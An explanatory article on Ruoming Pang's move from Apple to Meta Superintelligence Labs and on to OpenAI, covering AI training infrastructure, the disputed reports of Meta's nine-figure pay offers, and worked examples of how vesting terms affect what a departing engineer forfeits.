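# Meta Superintelligence Labs' nine-figure pay packages and the departure of Ruoming Pang

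## Who is Ruoming Pang, and why did Meta hire him?

Ruoming Pang is a software engineer who specialises in the computing systems behind large AI models. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, hired him from Apple in July 2025 with a pay package that Bloomberg put at more than $200 million over several years. He had left by mid-February 2026, after about seven months. On 25 February the technology news site The Information reported, citing an OpenAI spokesperson, that he had joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Reuters, *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*).

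### From Google to Apple

Pang is from Shanghai and earned his bachelor's degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He went on to earn a master's at the University of Southern California and, in 2006, a doctorate at Princeton, according to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026). He then worked at Google for about 15 years. Business Today credits him with co-founding Zanzibar, which checks whether users have permission to open items across Google's products, and with work on a large search system. Both are infrastructure for Google's services and have little to do with AI.

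Later he moved towards AI. In his last years at Google he led speech recognition work at Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research groups, and co-led the development of Lingvo, a software framework for building and training neural networks. KrASIA's *Trapped by silence* reports that more than 1,000 projects inside Google adopted it. Wallstreetcn's *14 billion yuan can't keep him!* (2026) reports that former Google colleagues described him as good at both machine learning and infrastructure, and suggests this mix may be one reason Apple wanted him.

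Apple recruited Pang in 2021 to run its team for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that a company adapts to many products. The team had roughly 100 people, according to Gurman's *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree* (2025), and most of the engineers reported directly to Pang. The team's models powered Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices that summarise emails, pick out urgent notifications and draw custom emoji.

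Those features had a poor reception, so the price Meta paid looks odd at first. By mid-2025 Apple's new AI leadership was considering models from OpenAI or Anthropic for the next version of Siri, and Gurman found that the talk had hurt morale on Pang's team. KrASIA asked why Meta would spend so much on someone who appeared, from outside, to have achieved little. Citing unnamed sources, it answered that Apple's secrecy hid good work. Apple didn't let the team publish anything until it shipped in a product, and the team had to shrink its models to fit Apple's own chips. One source said the unreleased models were close to those of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab. This flattering account comes from people close to the team, and outsiders can't check it.

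A system that Apple did publish is better evidence. *AXLearn* (Lee, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software on which Apple trains its models, and Pang is the corresponding author. A small group of Apple engineers began the software in late 2021. By 2025 it had hundreds of developers and supported more than 10,000 experiments at a time, on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Adding chips to a training job usually makes each one less efficient, because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. When Apple went from 8,192 to 32,768 chips on a model with 150 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the share of the chips' theoretical peak that went into useful training fell only from 40.6% to 37.6%. Apple's customers would not have seen this work, but Meta had good reason to care about it because it was about to build enormous data centres.

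### What "AI infrastructure" means

At Meta, Pang oversaw AI infrastructure for Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the company's AI division. This infrastructure covers the systems that train large models and those that run the finished models to answer users' requests.

Tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work in lockstep during training. Each group processes its own portion of the data, the groups exchange the resulting corrections to the model, and then all start the next round together. If one processor fails, the whole job stops under the usual design. Engineers replace the broken part, reconnect the machines and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

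This works at moderate scale but not at much larger scale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, by Meta engineers (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports that a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training. At 100,000 GPUs, the paper estimates a failure every 18 minutes, and a restart takes up to 10. That can leave as little as 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

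Their remedy is to split the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each running its own copy of the model. When a part fails, only its group drops out, and the others keep training. When that group returns, it fetches the model's current state from the others while they work. It contributes zero to that round's exchange of corrections but applies theirs, so its copy matches the others by the end of the round. On 98,000 GPUs this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%. The evidence that the method doesn't harm the finished model is weaker, because the team tested this on 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

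Some faults are worse because they don't stop the job. In the 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines that had been producing wrong numbers, and finding the causes took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped to huge values. Other parts only slow down. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on monitoring the traffic between processors, cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, long enough to slow thousands of rounds of training.

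Pang had worked on this kind of problem at Apple. The AXLearn software checks for machines that run slowly or sit idle, and it keeps spare ones ready to swap in. Lee and colleagues recorded one hardware failure that set back a training job on 32,768 chips by 21 minutes. The job took about 4 minutes to swap in new hardware and 9 to reload the checkpoint, and it spent the rest repeating lost work.

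Serving a model differs from training one because a user is waiting for the reply, so delay matters more than total volume. The two jobs still share a good deal of software. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a Meta system that moves data between processors for both. Apple's engineers were surprised to find that they could reuse much of AXLearn to serve models. On a small Llama model running on Google's chips, AXLearn produced 2.8 times as much text per second as vLLM, a widely used serving program, though vLLM's support for those chips was still experimental.

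Few people can run such systems, mostly because few places have them. *MCCL* names OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta among the labs racing to build single training clusters of more than 100,000 chips. Faults that are rare on a thousand machines become constant on a hundred thousand, and an engineer can hardly learn to manage them without working on a cluster that large. No one has counted the qualified people, so their scarcity is an inference from the engineering, though a fairly safe one. Pang had not published work at that scale. His largest documented run at Apple used about a third as many chips, of a different make. He is also not one of the 23 authors listed on Meta's fault-tolerance paper, which illustrates the kind of work his job involved but does not record what he did there.

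### Why Meta was buying talent

Meta entered the summer of 2025 behind its rivals. Its Llama 4 models, released that April, had disappointed, and critics accused the company of publishing misleading benchmark scores for them. Meta had repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the largest of the family, and had no "reasoning" model, the kind that works through a problem in steps before answering. It had also lost important Llama researchers to competitors and failed to buy two AI startups, Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity. Fortune (2025) reported these problems in its coverage of the reorganisation that followed.

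Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg responded by spending heavily to recruit people. He began in June, when Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that labels the data AI developers use to train their models. As part of the deal, Scale's 28-year-old co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta, as eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* describes.

On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff that all of Meta's AI work would be part of MSL, led by Wang as chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the software-hosting company GitHub, would lead products and applied research. The stated aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone". Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI that does tasks as well as humans or better; other definitions are stricter.

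The memo, which Fortune printed in full, introduced eleven new researchers and engineers. Pang was not among them because his move became public a week later, but the list helps explain why Meta hired him. Nearly all of the eleven had made their names designing or training models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. Only Joel Pobar's description centred on running models efficiently. Yet the memo presented computing power as one of Meta's chief advantages over smaller labs, and the company planned to spend $64 billion to $72 billion on data centres that year, compared with $28 billion of capital spending in 2023.

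Meta declined to comment on the hire when Bloomberg reported it, so its reasons can only be inferred. The most obvious is that idle chips are expensive. Raising effective training time from 44% to 80% gets about 1.8 times as much training out of the same hardware, and on budgets like Meta's, a far smaller gain would pay for a great many engineers. Such gains take large teams, so hiring a single manager isn't enough to get them, but a manager may bring a team along. Gurman reported that several of Pang's engineers were telling colleagues they planned to follow him out of Apple, to Meta or elsewhere.

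MSL took its lasting shape in August, when Wang divided it into four groups. Field (2025), in *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, quotes his memo on what each would do:

- TBD Lab, a small team under Wang himself, trains and scales the largest models.
- FAIR, Meta's long-standing research lab, supplies ideas for those models.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, turns the results into products.
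- MSL Infra builds the GPU clusters, data systems and developer tools that the rest of the division uses.

Pang's place in this structure is not entirely clear. ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*, summarising Bloomberg's account of the August plan, names Aparna Ramani as the head of MSL Infra, and Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* lists Amir Frenkel alongside her. But reports from February 2026 describe Pang as having overseen AI infrastructure for MSL. He may have taken over from them, or run the part of the work closest to model training.

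### The vocabulary of a pay package

Nobody has published Pang's contract. According to MacRumors' *Meta Offered Apple AI Executive Over $200 Million to Leave*, Bloomberg's sources described an offer of a salary, a signing bonus and a stock award, with the stock accounting for most of the value. The $200 million is therefore a headline value, the total if Pang meets every condition and stays to the end. How much a person actually receives from such a package depends on a few terms. The examples below use an invented engineer and are not based on Pang's contract.

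| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stock award | Shares that a company promises an employee, usually as restricted stock units, and hands over in instalments | Her employer promises her 4,000 shares over four years |
| Vesting | The point at which promised shares become the employee's own | 1,000 shares become hers each year; if she leaves after two years she keeps 2,000 and loses the rest |
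| Cliff | An initial period, often a year, before which nothing vests | With a one-year cliff, she gets no shares at all if she leaves in month eleven |
| Front-loading | Paying or vesting a larger share of the package in the first year than in later years | 2,000 of the 4,000 shares vest in year one |
| Performance condition | A target that someone must meet before the company pays part of an award | 500 of the shares vest only if the company's share price doubles |
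| Signing bonus | A payment for joining, usually in cash | She receives $500,000 with her first salary |
| Clawback | A clause that makes an employee who leaves early repay money already received | She resigns after six months and has to return the $500,000 |
| Make-whole award | Pay from a new employer that replaces what a recruit forfeits at the old one | A rival gives her shares worth as much as the 2,000 she left behind |

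### Timeline, June 2025 to February 2026

Reports disagree on how long Pang stayed at Meta. Reuters, Observer and Business Today say seven months, Wallstreetcn says six, and TelecomLive's *Apple’s senior AI engineer who joined Meta, leaves after 8 months* gives eight. They probably count between different dates, since none of them gives his first day. Bloomberg reported on 7 July that he was leaving Apple, but KrASIA reports that he was still there on 12 July, asking for permission to publish his team's results. The period from 7 July to the news of his departure from Meta on 25 February is more than seven and a half months, which rounds up to eight. A start in late July and an exit in mid-February would be six full months and part of a seventh.

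- **June 2025:** Meta buys 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion, and Wang joins Meta.
- **30 June 2025:** Zuckerberg announces MSL.
- **7 July 2025:** Bloomberg reports that Pang is leaving Apple for Meta.
- **Late July 2025:** Meta names Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, as MSL's chief scientist, as Wagner reported in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (2025).
- **August 2025:** Wang splits MSL into four groups, and Meta pauses most hiring in the division.
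- **End of 2025:** Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and the founder of FAIR, leaves the company.
- **Week of 16 February 2026:** Pang leaves Meta.
- **25 February 2026:** The Information reports that he has joined OpenAI.

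## How were Meta's nine-figure packages structured?

In early July 2025, Bloomberg and Wired published accounts of Meta's offers that don't match. Bloomberg reported that the packages consisted mostly of shares, which recruits would earn over years of service, and in full only if Meta did well. Wired reported that the packages paid more than $100 million in the first year alone. Both relied on unnamed sources.

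### Bloomberg's account: pay for staying

Pang's package had a headline value of more than $200 million over several years, and Apple didn't try to match it, Mark Gurman and Riley Griffin reported for Bloomberg on 9 July. The sum far exceeded what Apple pays any leader except its chief executive, Tim Cook, according to the Bloomberg text that The Japan Times carried.

Some outlets wrote that Pang's package exceeded Apple CEO Tim Cook's pay, but they were comparing several years of Pang's pay with one year of Cook's. *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Cook made $74.6 million in 2024. Bloomberg had earlier put Pang's offer at "tens of millions of dollars per year", which fits $200 million over either four years ($50 million a year) or six (about $33 million a year). No report gives the number of years.

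The rest of the account describes MSL recruits in general. 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M* quotes the main passage, on the mix of salary, signing bonus and shares. The salary and bonus were often large cash payments. Recruits who had to give up valuable shares in a startup might get a bigger signing bonus to compensate.

Much of the money depended on meeting performance targets and staying at Meta for years. Recruits might not receive all of it if they left early or if Meta's shares did badly, according to TipRanks' summary of Bloomberg. Some of the targets concerned the share price. 21CTO's *Why Meta Is Offering Over $200M to Top AI Engineers* gives the example of stock that vests only if Meta's shares rise by a minimum percentage over certain years. If that minimum were 20%, a rise of 19% would pay nothing. Nobody has reported the percentages in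 the real contracts.

Some contracts also ran longer than the industry's usual four years. AppleInsider says this applied to the whole team, while 21CTO and DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* say only that contracts may run longer. The weaker claim is more likely to be right, since at least one well-documented recruit signed for four years.

Much of the press assumed that these general terms applied to Pang's contract. Shibu wrote that most of Pang's pay depended on share-price targets and years of loyalty. heise online's *Apple AI expert poached* reported, citing Bloomberg, that his contract included performance targets, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* said the package depended on specific milestones.

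Pang's package may well have had the same structure as those of other major MSL hires. Bloomberg's sources called it "in line with" theirs, and Meta had no obvious reason to write him a different kind of contract. But "in line" could refer only to size, and the passage that 9to5Mac quotes is about MSL hires in general, not Pang specifically. The enlarged signing bonus probably didn't apply to him, because he came from Apple, a listed company, and no report mentions startup shares that he had to give up.

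### Wired's account: pay up front

Wired's Zoë Schiffer, whom the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, reported much faster payment. Meta was offering top researchers up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million of that in the first year. She reported that it had made at least ten offers on this scale to OpenAI staff, and that the first year's shares vested immediately.

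Immediate vesting is unusual. If Wired's sources were speaking literally, a recruit would own the first year's shares on arrival and could sell them as soon as Meta's trading rules allowed. Siegler points out that the tax would also be due early, and would take just over half of the money from a California resident. He assumed Meta had added a clawback in case a recruit left at once, but he had no evidence of one, and none appears in the passages he quotes.

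Bloomberg's terms give a recruit more reason to stay than Wired's, which mainly reward joining. On Wired's terms, an employee would have at least a third of the maximum after the first year. The remaining $200 million or so would come to about $67 million a year for three years, so each later year would pay less than the first. An award that vested in equal parts over six years would have paid out only a sixth after one year, and any part that also depended on the share price might have paid nothing.

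Meta had a reason to pay early because it was recruiting from private companies, where staff can usually sell their shares only when the employer arranges a sale. Meta's shares trade every day, which Siegler saw as an advantage over OpenAI. DeepLearning.AI's year-end review, *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, also singles out "liquid compensation", meaning cash or shares that a person can sell at once, as what set Meta's offers apart.

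Both accounts can be true, because they describe different people. Bloomberg's sources described the packages of people Meta had hired, while Wired described offers to senior OpenAI staff. A source who knew the contracts told Schiffer that none of the OpenAI employees who had moved to Meta received the $300 million offer. A single contract could also fit both accounts, with high pay in the first year followed by conditional shares spread over many later years.

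No source reports which pattern Pang's contract followed. Bloomberg's account is the better guide because it covers the group he joined, but a manager with a strong bargaining position could have negotiated different terms.

### The offers to Matt Deitke and Andrew Tulloch

Matt Deitke was 24 and had recently helped found a startup when Zuckerberg called him in the summer of 2025. Meta offered him about $125 million in stock and cash over four years, according to *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Deitke said no because he wanted to stay with his company.

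Zuckerberg then met Deitke in person, and Meta doubled the offer to about $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year. Magzter's *TECH TALENT WOOED WITH HUGE PAY PACKAGES JUST LIKE NBA STARS*, from the same Times article, reports that the jump startled Deitke so much that he asked his peers what to do. Some urged him to accept, and he did.

Andrew Tulloch worked at Facebook for years, then at OpenAI, before co-founding Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Zuckerberg first offered to buy the startup, according to *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025) in The Wall Street Journal. When Murati refused, he approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. His main target was Tulloch, whose offer could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, given "top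 bonuses and extraordinary stock performance".

Tulloch turned down Meta's offer, and none of his colleagues left at that point either, but he joined Meta that October. NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* stresses that his terms were not public and that it was unclear how they related to the earlier offer. The terms were still undisclosed in September 2026, when news broke that he was leaving, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology, 2026).

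| Recruit | Reported amount | Years | First-year share | Conditions | Accepted? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang | More than $200 million | "Several" | Not reported | None reported for him individually with certainty; MSL packages in general had performance and service conditions | Yes | Bloomberg, in The Japan Times |
| At least ten OpenAI staff | Up to $300 million each | 4 | More than $100 million | First-year stock vests immediately | Not by any of those who moved to Meta | Wired, quoted by Siegler |
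| Matt Deitke, first offer | About $125 million | 4 | Not reported | Not reported | No | New York Times, in The Star |
| Matt Deitke, revised offer | About $250 million | 4 | Up to $100 million | Not reported | Yes | New York Times, in Magzter |
| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion | At least 6 | Not reported | Top bonuses and exceptional share performance needed for the full sum | No; he joined later on undisclosed terms | Jin and Hagey |

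Deitke's accepted offer resembles Wired's description. Up to 40% of the money could arrive in the first year, compared with 25% under an even four-year schedule. So Meta's front-loaded offers weren't limited to people who declined. Tulloch's offer looks more like Bloomberg's description, with a long term and a total that depended heavily on the share price.

Neither man's offer is directly comparable to Pang's, because both had founded startups and, according to Bloomberg, Meta paid extra to people who gave up startup equity. Tulloch's equity could have been very valuable, since investors had recently put $2 billion into Thinking Machines. Meta's offers to the two men may have partly reflected their companies' prospects as well as their work.

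### The dispute over the figures

The best-known number of that summer came from Sam Altman, chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI. He said on his brother Jack's podcast on 17 June 2025 that Meta was making "giant offers" to many of his staff. He mentioned "$100 million signing bonuses" and yearly pay above that (Gerut, 2025, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta*).

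Altman also criticized the packages' design. He thought "a ton of upfront, guaranteed comp" would not produce a great culture, according to TechRepublic's *Altman Slams Meta Over ‘Crazy’ $100M Poaching Offers to Top OpenAI Researchers*. Bloomberg's sources described nearly the opposite structure three weeks later, while the one Wired's sources described was fairly close to Altman's description.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied at a staff meeting on 26 June. He said Altman was "being dishonest" by suggesting that Meta did this "for every single person", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*, which drew on a leak to The Verge. Wired's blunter version of his remarks includes the words "it's just a lie".

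In Wired's version, Bosworth also conceded that Meta was hiring for a small number of leadership roles and that those people "do command a premium". He said the $100 million was "all these different things", not a sign-on bonus. He disputed what form the money took and how many people could get it, but did not deny that some offers reached $100 million.

A recruit backed him up the same day. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers leaving OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, called reports that he was getting $100 million "fake news". Another user on X suggested that Altman had cited the number to make potential recruits feel underpaid, and Beyer agreed that it was a brilliant move. His denial is credible about his own offer, but it can't settle what Meta offered to more senior people.

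News reports from those weeks mostly support something between the two companies' accounts. In *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, Siegler reviewed them to find where the phrase came from. The New York Times reported seven- to nine-figure "compensation packages" on 10 June, a week before the podcast. The Wall Street Journal wrote on 22 June that Zuckerberg had offered "$100 million packages" to some people.

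The Information came closest to itemizing an offer. A researcher whose friends had received offers described eight figures a year in equity ($10 million to just under $100 million), plus an eight-figure signing bonus in cash. On those terms, a package could quickly pass $100 million without a nine-figure signing bonus.

Siegler concluded that the packages were probably real but doubted the $100 million bonuses. He thought it would make little sense to pay that much cash on the first day, because the recruit could then leave. After Wired's report, he moved closer to Altman's view. He argued that if $100 million arrives in the first year and the shares in it vest immediately, the arrangement is close enough to a signing bonus.

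Meta kept denying the figures but gave none of its own. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone called Wired's numbers false and said that people had "misrepresented" the packages "all over the place". He also called the description of Tulloch's offer "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depended on the stock rising.

This last remark is hard to reconcile with immediate vesting, because shares that a recruit owns outright are worth something even if the price never rises. Stone may have meant that the largest totals assumed a rising share price, as the Journal also reported of Tulloch's.

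Zuckerberg was even vaguer when Lessin (2025), in *Inside Zuckerberg's AI Playbook*, asked him whether packages of $100 million or $200 million were real. He said that many of the reported specifics weren't accurate, but that the market was very hot and it made sense to do "whatever it takes" to get the best 50 to 70 researchers when a company was about to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. That reasoning makes large offers more plausible. Paying 70 people $200 million each would cost Meta $14 billion, about the price of its stake in Scale AI.

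Everyone who described the packages had an interest in how they were perceived. Altman was trying to keep his staff, and a huge rumoured figure could make real offers look small. Bosworth was addressing colleagues at a company where, by Gerut's figures, median pay was $417,400 a year. It seems safe to say that Meta offered some people $100 million or more in total, but there is no good evidence that anyone got $100 million in cash for signing.

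### What a headline value measures

Salary is a small part of a nine-figure package. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) puts Meta's maximum base pay at $440,000 for research engineers and $480,000 for software engineers. Four years at the higher rate come to $1.92 million, less than 1% of a $200 million package. MSL recruits may well have earned higher salaries, but even $2 million a year would be only 4% of a four-year package of that size. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* nonetheless referred to "company-valuation-sized salaries".

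The totals are also easier to judge when spread over their years. Siegler puts Bosworth's own pay at just under $24 million a year, almost all of it in stock, which comes to nearly $100 million over four years. The June 2025 TechCrunch article *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* similarly said that a $100 million package over four years was not inconceivable for a very senior leader. If Pang's package ran for four years, it would still have paid about twice as much a year as the $25.5 million that chief operating officer Javier Olivan, Meta's best-paid executive, received in 2024.

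The more common mistake was to call the whole package a signing bonus. The headline of Fortune's *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff* (Nolan, 2025) presented Altman's claim as fact, although the summary beneath it attributed the figure to him. The New York Times used both terms in one article, describing signing bonuses that "top $100 million" and, further down, packages worth "as much as $100 million".

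Wccftech wrote that Meta had enticed Pang with a "$200 million signing bonus", but then listed the signing bonus as one of three components of the package. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* mistakenly described the offer that Tulloch declined as bonuses worth $1.5 billion. A reader who believes that Pang received $200 million for signing will badly misjudge how much he had received seven months later.

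Reports differ on whether the packages consisted of stock options or shares. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* says that they relied heavily on stock options, which could lose most of their value if Meta's shares fell. Bloomberg described shares. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so exercising it is worth nothing when the market price is lower, whereas a share that falls by 20% keeps 80% of its value. Shares with a price target are more like options, however, because they vest only above a certain price and pay nothing below it.

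A hypothetical contract shows how much the final payout can differ from the headline value. Suppose an engineer signs a five-year contract with a headline value of $200 million, with the shares valued at their price on the day she signs. She gets $20 million in salary and signing bonus, $90 million in ordinary shares, and $90 million in shares that vest only if Meta's share price has risen 50% by the end of the five years. She stays all five years and sells no shares before then.

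| Change in share price over five years | Cash | Ordinary shares | Conditional shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 50% | $20 million | $135 million | $135 million | $290 million |
| Up 40% | $20 million | $126 million | $0 | $146 million |
| Unchanged | $20 million | $90 million | $0 | $110 million |
| Down 30% | $20 million | $63 million | $0 | $83 million |

A journalist could truthfully report this contract as worth $200 million or up to $290 million, which is one reason to be careful about ranking the real offers by size. The Journal's figure for Tulloch was a best case that assumed exceptional growth. No report gives the share price used to calculate Pang's $200 million, or how much of the money was conditional.

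Meta later used share-price conditions in its top executives' pay, and those terms are public. In March 2026 it disclosed awards to five executives that included options to buy shares at prices from $1,116 to $3,727. Fortune (2026) calculated that Meta's shares, which traded at $671.34 in late April, had to rise 66% before even the options with the lowest exercise price were worth exercising.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* puts the potential payout at about $921 million each for Bosworth, Olivan and the product chief, Chris Cox. At the share price it assumes, about $296 million of each payout would come from restricted stock units, leaving roughly $625 million for the options, which would have paid nothing at April's price. The plan covers executives and is not direct evidence about researchers'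 contracts, but it is the clearest documented case at Meta of a headline value that depends mostly on a share price the company has yet to reach.

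## What would he give up by leaving after seven months, and could a rival replace it?

How much Pang gave up depends mostly on his vesting schedule, which nobody has published. Under different vesting schedules, two people whose packages had the same $200 million headline value could leave Meta in the same week, one with no stock and the other with $90 million of it.

### A worked example

The contract terms in this example are invented, not taken from reports about Pang. An engineer joins Meta on a four-year, $200 million contract that pays $180 million in stock and $20 million in cash. The cash is a $12 million signing bonus plus a salary of $2 million a year. The stock vests every three months, so when she leaves after seven months, two of the 16 vesting dates have passed.

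If the stock vests evenly, she receives a sixteenth of the $180 million, or $11.25 million, on each vesting date. She leaves with $22.5 million in stock and forfeits $157.5 million. These figures are based on the share price on the day she joined.

With a one-year cliff, she forfeits the full $180 million in stock, even though she has worked more than half the year. Five more months would have brought her $45 million.

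She would keep more if the stock were front-loaded. If half of it vests over the first year, each of the first four vesting dates brings her $22.5 million, so she leaves with $45 million and forfeits $135 million. Wired reported that in Meta's offers to OpenAI staff, the first year's shares vested on the day they joined. If her first half vested that way, she would keep $90 million.

A performance condition makes the loss harder to measure. Suppose half her stock ($90 million) vests evenly over four years, and the other half vests at the end of that period only if Meta has met a target. After two vesting dates, she has received $11.25 million and would forfeit $168.75 million on paper. Of that, $78.75 million depends only on her staying, and the other $90 million also depends on the target. If she gives the target a 30% chance, the conditional stock is worth $27 million to her. Her expected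 loss is then $105.75 million, which a rival could cover by offering 63% of the paper amount.

The 30% is arbitrary, and the calculation is a little crude. If the target is a 20% rise in the share price, the conditional shares will be worth at least $108 million whenever they vest, so a 30% chance of them is worth $32.4 million or more. But a target can be so high that few people would give it a 30% chance. The first share-price milestone for the executives' options, $1,116.08 according to Bloomberg's *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO* (2026), was 75% above Meta's share price in the week Pang left.

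### Meta's share price during Pang's stay

Meta's shares closed at $718.35 on 7 July 2025, the day Bloomberg reported Pang's move. This is calculated from MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms (META) Stock Price, News & Analysis*, which gives a close of $720.67 on 8 July, up $2.32 on the day. On 17 February 2026, the first trading day of the week in which he left, the shares were 11% lower than on 7 July, having closed at $639.29 according to price data from Stock Alarm.

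Meta's share price fell by between 6% and 17%, depending on the days chosen, and no report states which price Meta used for his award. Closing prices in July 2025 ranged from $695.21 to $773.44, according to Convex's *Meta (META) in 2025*, and by Friday 20 February the shares had recovered to $655.66.

If Meta converted the invented contract's $180 million into a fixed number of shares at the 7 July price, the engineer would get about 250,600 shares, worth $160.2 million on 17 February.

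| How the stock vests | Vested after seven months | Forfeited on paper | Expected loss, July price | Expected loss, February price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | $22.5 million | $157.5 million | $157.5 million | $140.2 million |
| Evenly, with a one-year cliff | $0 | $180 million | $180 million | $160.2 million |
| Half in the first year | $45 million | $135 million | $135 million | $120.1 million |
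| Half evenly, half at the end if Meta meets a target (30% chance) | $11.25 million | $168.75 million | $105.75 million | $94.1 million |

Because the share price fell, she forfeits $17.3 million less by leaving than she would have at the July price, assuming even vesting, and a rival needs that much less to replace the forfeited pay. The shares she already owns have lost value too, but she keeps those whether she stays or goes, so they shouldn't affect her decision.

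A share-price target makes the effect stronger. A target 20% above the July price would be about $862, and by 17 February the shares had to rise 35% to reach it. If she lowered her estimate of the chance of that from 30% to 20%, her expected loss would fall to $86.1 million, about half the forfeited stock's paper value at the July price.

Meta's share price fell unevenly. It peaked at $790 on 12 August and was still at $738.36 on 24 October, according to Stock Analysis' *Meta Platforms Stock Price History*, but ended the month at $648.35. On 29 January 2026 it jumped 10% to $738.31, above its level when Meta hired Pang, and by 17 February it had fallen 13%. In those 19 days the engineer's unvested stock would have lost $21.7 million, almost as much as her first two vesting dates had been worth, so the amount at stake would have changed during any negotiation with a rival in those weeks.

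### When it pays to leave

Someone in this position gains by leaving if:

*rival's offer + value of the new job > (remaining pay × chance of earning it) + value of the old job*

"Value" here means how much the person would pay to have one job rather than the other, leaving aside the money each job brings. It includes colleagues, choice of projects, trust in management and anything else that matters to them. If the old employer can claw back a signing bonus, the repayment also goes on the right-hand side.

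Take the contract with the performance condition, where the expected loss at February's share price is $94.1 million. If the engineer likes both jobs equally, any offer above that is enough. If the new job is worth $20 million more to her, she will move for anything above $74.1 million, and if she prefers Meta by the same amount, the rival must pay more than $114.1 million. (These sums leave out her salary, on the assumption that a rival would pay a similar one.)

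Each part of the formula is a personal estimate. She might think Meta could dismiss her before the four years are up, which lowers the value even of stock that vests with time alone. After seven months at Meta, she may also know more than investors do about how its AI work is going. Two people with identical contracts can therefore need very different offers, depending on how optimistic they are.

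Computing power can be part of a job's value. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, suggest that researchers may leave young labs partly because those labs struggle to get enough chips for their experiments. That reason applies less to Meta, which was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres.

The rival's offer and the remaining pay must also cover the same period. The engineer forfeits $140.2 million under even vesting, but she would have had to work another 41 months to get it. Suppose a rival normally pays someone of her standing $30 million a year in stock. That comes to $102.5 million over 41 months, so the rival has to add only $37.7 million to its normal pay. Calling the whole $140.2 million the price of leaving is misleading, because the rival's normal pay over the same months would replace most of it.

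When stock vests in equal quarterly instalments, very little of the pay is deferred, because each instalment roughly pays for the three months just worked. If she leaves one month after a vesting date, she loses about $3.75 million for work already done, at the July price. With a one-year cliff, leaving after seven months loses her all seven months' worth, or $26.25 million. A cliff gives people a reason to stay by withholding pay for past work, while equal vesting does so only if the employer pays more than anyone else would, and a rival with enough money can outbid it.

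### How a make-whole award cancels deferred pay

Suppose that a rival adds to its normal offer a make-whole award worth exactly the engineer's expected remaining pay. The same amount is now on both sides of the condition and cancels out:

*rival's normal offer + value of the new job > value of the old job*

Her unvested Meta stock no longer affects the decision. If she likes the two jobs equally, any normal offer above zero is enough. In practice, the rival can count part of its normal pay towards replacing the stock, since both cover the same months of work, so it needs a smaller award.

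When the engineer resigns, she forfeits $140.2 million in shares under even vesting, or $160.2 million under a one-year cliff. Meta can use those shares to hire or keep somebody else, while a rival would bear the expense of replacing them. Deferred pay therefore deters companies that value an employee at less than the cost of replacing her stock. A rival willing to spend up to $150 million on the engineer could replace her shares under even vesting but not under the cliff. A rival willing to spend $250 million could hire her in either case, unless Meta raised its own offer.

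The rival also has to decide how to value shares that vest only if a target is met. If it replaces $168.75 million of forfeited stock at full paper value, with shares that vest with time alone, the engineer gets $63 million more than she expected from Meta. A careful rival would offer less, but it may not know how likely she thinks the target is to be met, and she has good reason to sound confident.

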